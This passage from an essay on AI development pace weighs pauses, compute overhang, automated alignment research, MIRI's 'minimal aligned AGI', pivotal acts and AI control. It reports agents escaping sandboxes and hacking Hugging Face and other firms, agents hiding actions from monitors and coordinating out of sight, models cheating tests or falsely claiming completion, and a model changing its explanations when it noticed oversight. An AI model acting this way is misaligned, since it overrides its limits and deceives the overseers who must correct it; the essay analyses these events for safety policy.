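Laboratories could also use the extra hardware for purposes other than making AI more capable. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that normally devotes half of its compute to capability research. If its total compute quadruples during a one-year pause, it can then resume progress at its old speed by devoting only an eighth of the new total to that research, leaving the rest for safety research and customers. In this model the overhang does no harm, as long as someone can hold the laboratory to the smaller share.

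In one version, the laboratory first spends all its compute on safety research, then carries out the development it would have done anyway while spare compute still goes to safety. This gives an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Those figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan says nobody has measured. The 75% is also the AI Futures Project's judgement, made for a worked example. The result about the laboratory's speed is more certain because it follows from arithmetic once compute quadruples.

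Slowing down has a different effect from stopping and then catching up. In the earlier example, if AI progressed at half speed from year 1, it would reach level 3 in year 5 and level 4 in year 7. Danger would begin as late as after a three-year pause with no catching up, but researchers would have two years between levels 3 and 4 instead of one. The extra hardware would still accumulate, so laboratories could speed up sharply if the slowdown collapsed.

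### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. In August, it paused for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, restarting on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic says it also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

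These pauses were far too short to test the overhang argument. If leading training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow about 5% in 11 days, which is too little to detect among the ordinary differences between models. Chip-makers had no reason to change their plans, and investors had no time to lose interest. The pauses also covered only part of the industry, so they don't show how laboratories would behave when a long, general pause ended.

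They do give a little evidence about what a company can achieve while it isn't training stronger models. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and OpenAI said it fixed the problems before resuming. This was useful safety work with existing models, but it concerned computer security, not the harder question of whether a more capable AI would be aligned.

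Outsiders could check only some of OpenAI's security overhaul. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI also decided for itself when its models were safe enough to train again. A government deciding whether it was safe to end a pause would need better evidence than the company's word.

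Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a longer slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gan reports that he argued slower gains in capability could add a year or two for alignment research, testing and studying what happens inside models. He also thought that safety researchers can do much more with current models than with earlier ones. If he is right, extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when Belrose complained that researchers in a pause would have nothing better than GPT-4 to work with.

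Altman agreed publicly that the industry should pace itself, which is partly consistent with his position in 2023, when he wanted AGI to improve slowly once it had arrived. Companies might cooperate on a slower pace now that two rival chief executives have called for one, but that doesn't show they could keep it up while their supply of chips kept growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Amodei's year or two would last at least that long, so the rival could catch up unless it slowed down as well.

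## Whether safety gains more from extra years or from a slower transition

A slowdown like the one Amodei proposes would give safety researchers more time with systems close to AGI, whereas halting AI at the level of GPT-4 would have given them extra years with much weaker systems. According to the overhang argument, time close to AGI is more valuable, because a sudden jump is more dangerous than having fewer years to prepare. Someone who agrees might prefer reaching AGI in eight years, with near-AGI systems for the last two, to reaching it in twelve, with near-AGI systems for only the last year.

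### Why a faster jump is more dangerous

In his talk at Anthropic, Davidson considered what would happen if AGI made software progress ten times as fast. He compared this to going from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4 in a year, except that progress would start from a system that could already do all of a leading laboratory's research. Dangerous new abilities might appear during that year, just as existing alignment methods stopped working. He thought the speed would also increase the risks of misuse, social disruption and a small group gaining too much power.

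Suppose a laboratory needs three months to notice and correct a fault in its models. If progress becomes ten times faster, its models will improve as much in those three months as they used to in two and a half years, and the correction may no longer work. A faster transition is therefore more dangerous if safety work doesn't speed up too. But the AI that speeds up capability research might also speed up safety research. If both went ten times as fast, the faster transition would set safety researchers back much less, although legislators and courts would still work at their usual pace.

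### What people could learn near AGI

Researchers can't properly test a method for catching a deceptive AI until they have an AI that is good at deception. Until then, they have to guess what a stronger model would do or train a weaker one to misbehave. Failures near AGI would also give more relevant warnings, ideally while the damage was still limited. A slower transition would give institutions a chance to adjust to AI that was already changing people's work.

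Near-AGI systems could also do some of the research. If a laboratory has 200 safety researchers and its AI can do the work of 2,000 more, the laboratory can do eleven times as much safety research in a year. Once researchers have the finished system to study, Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a safety windfall.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that building smarter and smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make safe ones. Developers train an AI until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how to make it reliably care about anything its developers choose. Building more AIs sooner doesn't solve that problem. They are right that having a near-AGI system isn't the same as understanding it, but having one should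 help people understand it, unless experiments can't easily supply the missing knowledge.

### Work that takes years however many people do it

Soares thinks much of the missing knowledge is of this kind. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so somehow gets all 900 divisible person-years done.

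He considers the study of existing models' behaviour mostly divisible, because thousands of people can make observations at the same time. Theoretical work on how minds pursue goals seems to him mostly serial, with each step having to wait for the one before. He doubts that a large team could have produced general relativity quickly. He also thinks that fields often advance only when students who grew up with flawed concepts replace them with better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five intense years at the end won't be enough. He therefore rejects the common defence that capability research helps alignment more than it speeds up AGI. In his view, such research usually advances divisible work but uses up the time needed for serial work, which is the bottleneck.

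Soares's figure of 25 years is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If the longest piece of work that must be done in sequence takes three years, most of the extra years before AGI would add little that more people couldn't provide. Soares also takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineers can usually divide up their work much better, as wartime projects showed. His defenders reply that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle.

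Better organisation can make some work more divisible. Epoch AI has proposed that research progress depends on either the people and equipment available or the tools for dividing and coordinating their work, whichever is scarcer. Teams of AI agents are one such tool. Faster thinking could also shorten serial work, because Soares measures serial time in years of human thought. An AI that thought 25 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in one year. Human checks and slow experiments would still take just as long, but the serial argument is much weaker if people can trust AI with the theoretical work.

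### Whether the lessons carry over

Learning from weaker systems helps only if the lessons still hold for stronger ones. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance to. So at some point they have to rely on methods they have tested only on systems too weak to do irreparable harm, or in situations where such harm was impossible. Yudkowsky and others expect so much to change at that point that some important method will fail.

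More hopeful researchers reply that a method won't necessarily fail just because conditions change. If AI improves gradually and a method keeps working on each new model, it may well work on the next one too. This argument is reasonable for faults that show up in testing, but much less reassuring for an AI that behaves well only because it can't yet get away with misbehaving, since such an AI would also have a long record of good behaviour.

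The worry that lessons from near-AGI systems won't carry over to AGI applies even more strongly to experiments on the models of 2026, which are less like AGI than those systems will be. This worry is often given as a reason to want more years before AGI, but it supports waiting only if people use the extra years for work that doesn't depend on current models, such as theory or treaties.

### What automated alignment researchers can do

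Some of the best evidence about help from AI comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study released in August. The researchers had AI agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including lying under pressure, giving in to a user's false beliefs and helping with harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, sharing their results with each other.

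A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents' methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

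For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour, so a laboratory could afford many attempts.

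In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a more capable model, Opus 4.8, that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This test is closer to what a developer would need near AGI, where each model might help to align a stronger successor. However, Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through a long period of further training on other tasks.

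The study is good evidence that AI can already speed up alignment work that people know how to measure, but weaker evidence about the kind of work Soares considers serial. The agents mostly refined published ideas, and on the problem of giving in to users, 98% of their methods used the same known technique. When Chen and colleagues required more original ideas on two problems, an AI judge rated the agents' winning ideas more original than the human ones. In a broader test of behaviour, one of these ideas did much better than the agents' usual approach and the other did worse.

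### When nobody can check the answer

Tests can't score the answers to some alignment questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI help with alignment research could lead developers to trust a dangerous system, even if none of the AIs doing the research were trying to deceive them. Before a laboratory can use its next model, somebody has to judge how likely the model is to have hidden aims. That means deciding what the test results show about alignment, and how far several reassuring results might share the same mistake. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, and people find out they were wrong only after they have started using the model.

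AI systems that do research could make this problem worse. If developers train them on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that human reviewers don't notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent researchers. Bowkis and colleagues see a warning in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

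Cheating was much rarer in the Anthropic study. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and most of those agents had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable AI researcher might hide its cheating better. Using teams of agents may also be a problem, because in another experiment, reported on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

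Capability research is less affected by these problems, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. Near-AGI systems might therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. If capabilities advance ten times as fast and alignment only three times as fast, a year near AGI would produce a lot of safety research but still leave it further behind capabilities.

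### A warning in July 2026

Failures of weaker systems are useful warnings only if people notice and respond. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

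Besides pausing some of its training, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also began training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, because many of the agents had resorted to hacking after getting stuck. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company had concluded by November that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

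Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one of OpenAI's own tests of computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with the next one, GPT-6 Astra. But in tests of whether it could evade oversight, Astra sometimes recognised that it was being watched and changed its explanations accordingly. The better score is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret because the model's reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

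OpenAI did learn from a system weaker than AGI, and it did so within months. Yet much of what it changed didn't require the incident. The company had already built strong safeguards for its customers but hadn't applied them to these tests. It later found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could make it more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. A more careful laboratory could have taken that precaution beforehand. But OpenAI could hardly have learned from much weaker models how agents that were supposed to work alone would find each other, divide up tasks and persuade one another to set aside their ethical reservations.

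There was also a delay between the first warning signs and any response. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how important this was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence, found by an outside researcher months later, that the agents had been testing Hugging Face's defences since 13 May. The break-in came two months after that testing began. If progress were ten times faster than normal, nearly two years' worth would happen in two months.

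Other companies were slow to notice or report similar failures. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* records that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after a newspaper asked. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. A gradual approach to AGI gives people more chances to catch such failures, but these cases suggest that laboratories will miss many of them.

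### How governments responded

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

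California sued OpenAI in November under existing public nuisance and unfair competition law. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) finds that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the European Union's AI law, but that future incidents may not be.

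These responses support both sides. A failure that anyone could understand got more attention from lawmakers than abstract warnings usually do, so extra years without such failures might not produce much legislation. But officials could immediately use only rules that legislators had already passed. A working system of inspections requires much more than a bill, a subpoena or a lawsuit, and a treaty between rival countries requires more still. Agencies have to hire and train inspectors, and negotiators have to build trust, which takes years even when everyone is alarmed. If near-AGI systems exist for only a year before AGI, a failure in that year could probably strengthen existing rules but not create a new international regime.

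### When a year near AGI is worth several earlier years

In this invented example, safety needs 25 units of divisible work and 10 units of serial work, and people complete one unit of each in an ordinary year. Near AGI, with AI's help, they complete ten units of divisible work a year. The table compares the two timetables from the start of the section, first if AI can't speed up serial work, then if it makes serial work four times as fast.

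| Timetable | Divisible work done | Serial work done without AI's help | Serial work done four times as fast near AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 12 years, with 1 year near AGI | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| AGI in 8 years, with 2 years near AGI | 26 | 8 | 14 |

The slower timetable fails because people don't finish the divisible work. Under the faster one they do, but they complete the 10 units of serial work in time only if AI at least doubles the pace during the two years near AGI. In this example, the faster timetable gives up five ordinary years for one extra year near AGI, which is better for divisible work whenever people get more of it done in a year near AGI than in five ordinary ones.

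The Anthropic study makes a fivefold gain in measurable alignment work plausible. Doubling the pace of theoretical work is more doubtful, because people would have to trust conclusions they can't easily check. The value of a year near AGI also depends on whether laboratories look for failures and devote a large part of their AI's labour to safety. If they spend nearly all of that labour on building the next model, that year could be worth less than an ordinary one. The near-AGI systems also have to be similar enough to AGI for the lessons to carry over, but weak enough for people to survive the failures.

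Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that AGI should come sooner. Developers could take the 11 ordinary years of the slower timetable and then slow down to spend two years near AGI instead of one. People would complete 31 units of divisible work and at least 13 of serial work, more than enough of both. Hurrying is better only if nobody could slow down near AGI, perhaps because rivals wouldn't wait, and if building AGI earlier would lengthen the period with near-AGI systems.

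## The acute risk period and the case for a minimal aligned AGI

The acute-risk argument starts from the premise that rivals won't wait. If several companies and governments are close to building AGI, a careful laboratory that slows down alone protects nobody from the others. MIRI described what such a laboratory could do instead in a short section of its December 2017 fundraising appeal, titled "Strategic background".

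### From a good future back to the present

MIRI reasoned backwards from a long-run future that had turned out well. It asked what had most likely happened just before, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do now.

In a good future, humanity has worked out what is best for all sentient beings and brought it about. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say with confidence what that would be, and that anyone who rushed to impose their own idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore needs a stable period before it tries to settle the long-run future, so that people can improve their judgement and learn to align AI systems that act entirely on their own. That period can't begin until the acute risk period ends, because as long as somebody might destroy the world with an AGI, people would be making permanent decisions under severe time pressure.

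MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would take some new technology. It thought there were several candidates but didn't list them. It also expected AGI to arrive before any of them, so it thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an AGI develop it. The AGI would carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks for its operators rather than run the world, and would have only the capabilities those tasks required. MIRI called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI".

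Whoever built a minimal aligned AGI would need a lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety. They would also need what MIRI called an "operationally adequate" project, with tight security, secret research, ample resources, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good. Its staff would put alignment first and habitually look for ways their system could fail. They would know which problem each part of the system solved and how the parts fitted together, much as the designers of secure software can explain why it has no hidden weaknesses.

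Such understanding depends on decisions researchers make much earlier. MIRI expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after the fact without delays of several years, so researchers would have to steer towards designs that were easier to understand. MIRI aimed its own research at this last step.

Some readers mistook this scenario for MIRI's own plan to build an AGI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that it was the course of events that would surprise MIRI least if things went well. Such a scenario could still be unlikely. If humanity had a 10% chance of a good outcome, and three-fifths of the good outcomes came about this way, the chance of events going this way would be only 6%.

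### Why the AGI should be minimal

Other readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", as if MIRI were recommending that developers do only as much alignment work as they had to. Bensinger answered that only the capabilities should be minimal, and that developers should make alignment their top priority and build in far more safety than seems necessary.

Developers have to align every capability they add, and each one is another place where something can go wrong. If each capability had an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal fault, a system with four capabilities would have an 81% chance of being free of such faults, and a system with twenty would have only a 36% chance. Real faults wouldn't be independent, but the example shows why a developer might leave out a useful capability.

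Keeping an AGI weak does not make up for poor design, however. Bensinger wanted a system that would work, or fail safely, even if it turned out much smarter than its builders intended. One reader asked about running a system with a known, unsolved problem at a scale too small for the problem to appear. A reply under the post warned that anyone who had to rely on this with their first AGI was probably "in a really bad state". Such a system might look for harmful solutions and fail only because it had too little hardware, whereas a safe system wouldn't look for them at all. A hardware overhang would make the flawed system especially dangerous, since anyone who stole the software could run it on a larger cluster.

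*Minimality principle*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of alignment research, applies the same idea to plans. Under this principle, the first AGI should carry out the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan looks less dramatic from outside. Searching every field of knowledge for a way to reach a goal is dangerous, so the AGI should do it rarely and only with its operators' permission. By this standard, designing an ambitious machine might be safer than persuading governments to cooperate, because persuasion requires a detailed model of human minds.

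Keeping an AGI's capabilities to a minimum may be very hard. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that more power is useful for almost any task, so an AI will tend to seek it unless its designers prevent this in many places. Narrow abilities also tend to come with broader ones. In *AGI Ruin*, he gives the example that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

A commenter on Bensinger's post doubted that a minimal AGI was possible, suggesting that intelligence might be like arithmetic, where someone who understands it can build a perfect calculator and someone who doesn't will build a useless one. Present models don't fit this comparison, since they are good at some tasks and poor at others. But developers don't pick a model's abilities one at a time, and it is unclear how they could train a model to have only the few abilities a minimal AGI needs.

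### An AGI that carries out tasks

MIRI expected the minimal aligned AGI to be task-directed. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines this as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which takes limited effort to complete. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Being task-directed is separate from being minimal, which means having few capabilities.

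MIRI had been interested in such systems for some time. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, describes the problem of building an AGI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars. A task-directed AGI should stop when the job is done, and it can ask its users what they meant before or during the task. Specifying "cure cancer" in a way that rules out killing patients is hard, but probably easier than specifying everything people value. Arbital describes the improvement as perhaps a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

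The disadvantage is that a task-directed AGI does what its operators want for as long as they control it, so the temptation to misuse it persists. This is one reason MIRI's plan depends on trustworthy leaders. In a comment on Bensinger's post, MIRI explained that these leaders must all understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that those without technical expertise must not be able to stop the technical leaders from deleting the code or abandoning the project.

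Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the benefits of task-directed systems outweighed their drawbacks. On Arbital, he compared them with an AI that predicts what instructions a person would give and follows those. He argued that a task-directed system that had to consult people about every important decision would soon become impractical, especially if those people needed advice from other AIs to answer. He thought that the predictive AI's wrong predictions would mostly cause harmless failures. His opponent replied that it was probably much easier to build an AI that avoids unnecessary side effects than one that correctly predicts what people would approve of.

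They didn't settle this question, and it affects the case for speed. If Christiano is right, a careful project that chose a task-directed design would be slower than rivals that let their systems decide more for themselves, so it would need a longer lead.

### Pivotal acts

The task a minimal aligned AGI is meant to perform is usually called a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, this definition dates from 2015, but most people probably learned the term from context after it became popular around 2021. They often use it more narrowly to mean an action that ends the acute risk period.

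Arbital defines "pivotal act" strictly because researchers can argue, by some roundabout route, that almost any project matters to humanity's survival. A cure for cancer, however beneficial, would not count, because other people could still build a catastrophic AGI the next day. Scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running them as software 10,000 times faster would count, because they could do 27 years of thinking in a day and work on alignment without hurrying. On the narrower definition, that wouldn't end the acute risk period unless they also found a way to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AGI.

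Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Red aces are superintelligences that are good for humanity, black aces are disastrous ones, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. A safe and useful voice assistant is another low card. A card matters only if it stops the dealing or greatly increases the share of red aces. Developers of limited AI therefore have to find a pivotal act that can be performed by an AI much safer to build than an AGI that could do anything.

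Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI too weak to be dangerous could never perform a pivotal act, an action that prevents other developers from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Those developers don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the project trying to stop them. If a harmless system were enough, people could probably do the job already. To show roughly how much power is needed, he uses the example of burning every GPU, the kind of chip that most AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, and chose it as a slight overestimate.

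If he is right, even a minimal aligned AGI would be extremely powerful, and its builders would have to align it on the first serious attempt. His evidence is mainly that nobody has found a weaker act that would work, and he assumes that one project has to stop all the others. Critics dispute that assumption. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, for example, argues for many smaller acts by many people and institutions.

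### Why the danger doesn't pass by itself

Yudkowsky thinks that caution among the leading companies would prolong the acute risk period, not end it. Suitable chips are all over the world and researchers keep publishing better methods, so ever smaller organisations will be able to build a dangerous AGI. He guesses that five more will be able to do so within two years of the first. If the strongest developers all hold back, the others will still gain that ability, though later, unless chips and algorithms stop improving everywhere.

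Falling costs make this plausible. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, as in the estimates described earlier, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost between about $110 million and $170 million in three years. This probably exaggerates what small developers would gain, because many of the better methods help mainly in large training runs. But even a tenth of the progress in algorithms could make such a run affordable for many more organisations over a decade or two.

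The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of organisations able to build AGI, even if each is fairly careful. Suppose each has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The yearly risk is then 2% with one organisation, about 11% with six, and about 33% with twenty. This is why the acute-risk argument treats delay as dangerous, especially once many organisations could build AGI.

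The calculation assumes that defences do not improve as more organisations become able to build a dangerous system. By the time the twentieth can do so, the leading organisations may have much better AI for detecting and containing such a system, and governments may have started to inspect large data centres. The faster capability spreads, the less time the leading organisations and governments have to prepare.

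### How far open models trail the leaders

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or retrain it, while the best closed models stay on their developers' servers. The delay before an open model matches a closed one is therefore a rough guide to how long developers can keep a capability to themselves.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. In May 2026, it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled furniture.

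*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how long open models took to match a score after a closed model first reached it. They took four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, where developers couldn't see the test questions. Developers of open models may have trained on public questions or tuned their models to do well on them.

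The longer figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside companies, whose technical errors can lower the scores, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests. But the analysts suspect that open models are even further behind on real work than on private benchmarks. Overall, open models seem to trail by four to ten months.

Even a model that trails the leaders can be good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Likewise, a developer with an open model that can destroy the world would be dangerous even if someone else had a better model.

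Other closed developers are even closer to the leader. In Epoch AI's May figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, with margins of error wide enough to change the order. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The leader's advantage over its nearest rivals was about a third of the average gap to open models, and may not be real.

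These delays might be longer for AGI. A company that built one could keep it secret so rivals couldn't study it or train their own models on its answers. Developers of open models might stop publishing their most dangerous work, and an AGI might need more chips than most people could get. Still, the evidence of 2026 gives little support to a project that counts on being years ahead.

### What MIRI did and didn't recommend

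MIRI's reasoning does not imply that AGI should come sooner. In 2017, MIRI thought that no existing project met its conditions, so speeding up AGI then would have helped only inadequate projects. MIRI wanted a careful project to have a lead so that the project could spend much of that lead on safety. MIRI also warned that most designs would need years of extra work to align, which is a reason to slow down if the leading design is one of them.

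MIRI described only the route it thought most likely, but it also wanted some of the world's resources to go to less likely solutions. It has since completely changed its position on the strategy.

Anyone who wants to turn this picture into an argument for building AGI sooner has to add four premises:

1. A careful project will build AGI before any careless one.
2. The careful project will be able to align its system in the time available.
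3. By acting sooner, it will prevent others from causing a catastrophe that they would otherwise have caused.
4. No slower route would end the acute risk period, or make it safe enough to wait, at a lower risk.

A project can't show that it is the careful one just by believing so. Suppose three leading laboratories each believe this about themselves and all speed up by a year. None gains a lead, and all three lose a year of safety research. An outsider would have to judge them by something like MIRI's conditions. OpenAI's escaped agents and the weaknesses that outside evaluators found in its systems suggest that at least one leading company didn't meet the security condition in 2026.

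The lack of time for alignment is a bigger problem. If most designs need several years of extra alignment work and the leading developer is only a few months ahead, it will lose its lead long before it finishes. The plan then works only if the design is unusually easy to align. Today's leading models don't appear to be, since developers can't yet explain most of what goes on inside them. AI help might shorten the work, as Anthropic's experiments suggest, but mainly for problems that researchers can measure.

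Building an aligned AGI sooner prevents harm from other projects only if the AGI can stop them and its operators are willing to use it for that. A project that builds a safe AGI and simply sells access to it leaves careless rivals free to continue. Its success may even speed them up by showing that AGI is possible and attracting investors to the field.

Whether a slower route exists depends mostly on governments. If they could track chips and prevent dangerous training everywhere, they could keep the yearly risk low while researchers worked on alignment, and nobody would need to rush. Yudkowsky's objection that holding back only delays the danger applies to agreements that let hardware and algorithms keep improving. It is much weaker against an agreement that restricts both, though such an agreement would be harder to reach and enforce.

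### A lead that won't last

The case for speed is strongest when a careful project really is ahead but won't be for long. Suppose it could build AGI now, a careless rival will build it in 12 months, and a pivotal act would take two months to carry out. The project then has ten months for safety work. If it needs eight, it finishes with two months to spare. If it instead waits six months to build the AGI, and the rival doesn't wait, it finishes four months too late.

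In general, with a lead of *L* months and a pivotal act that takes *A* months, the project has

*L* − *A*

months in which to make its AGI safe. Every month it waits before building the AGI comes out of that time, unless it can do the same safety work without having the AGI. And if its lead is shrinking, perhaps because a richer rival is buying more chips, an AGI in 2028 could leave it more time for safety than one in 2032. Refusing to build AGI at all would then simply leave the decision to the rival.

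This is a serious argument, and general advice to be patient doesn't answer it. But it applies only to a project that is close to AGI and has good reason to think it can finish the safety work. Such a project should also use nearly all of its lead to make the system safe, so the argument doesn't justify a company releasing its AGI as soon as it works.

It is unclear whether leads are shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* found that the delay for open models was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Epoch AI's two estimates don't show the delay shrinking either. But these estimates compare open models with closed ones, and the careful project's most dangerous rival is more likely to be another closed developer a few weeks or months behind.

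The argument also does not, in general, support speeding up the whole field. If every project doubled its speed, the 12-month lead in the example would become a six-month lead, leaving only four months for safety work that needs eight. The careful project would then have to do that work twice as fast as well. It would gain far more from speeding up alone, for example by keeping its discoveries secret, or from anything that slowed its rivals.

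## The risks of using AGI to end the period, and the alternatives

A careful project with a short lead might be able to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic AGI, but only by building and using an extremely powerful AGI itself. Doing so would impose a transition risk on the whole world. The plan makes sense only if this risk is smaller than the risk from the rivals it would stop, and no other way of stopping them is safer.

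### The AGI might be misaligned

The project's own AGI could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI's technical governance team treat loss of human control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They think developers can't inspect a leading AI system's motives and don't know how to, even in principle. A system that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may have detected that it is being tested, and a rushed project has little time to find out which.

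Defenders of the plan reply that a task-directed AGI needs much less alignment than an AI that runs the world. Some alignment researchers doubt that such a system is much easier to align, because it can't avoid harmful side effects without knowing a great deal about what people consider harmful. Even if it is easier, nobody has yet shown how to align a task-directed system powerful enough to end the acute risk period.

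Another reply is that the builders needn't fully trust their AGI. Barnett and Scher mention a sequence of arguments that a project could rely on as its systems improve. At first, the developers argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, they argue that monitoring and restrictions would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one, an approach known as AI control. Later they need evidence that it wouldn't try, and eventually they defer to its judgement. A project might be able to carry out its pivotal act at the second stage, while people still watched everything the system did.

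This would work best for tasks whose results people can check. If the AGI designs a machine that its operators could not have designed themselves, they may not notice a hidden fault until they have built and used the machine. Barnett and Scher want every project to have a plan for either succeeding safely or noticing that its approach is too dangerous, but they think writing one may be impossible in the near future.

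### A safe system might be too weak

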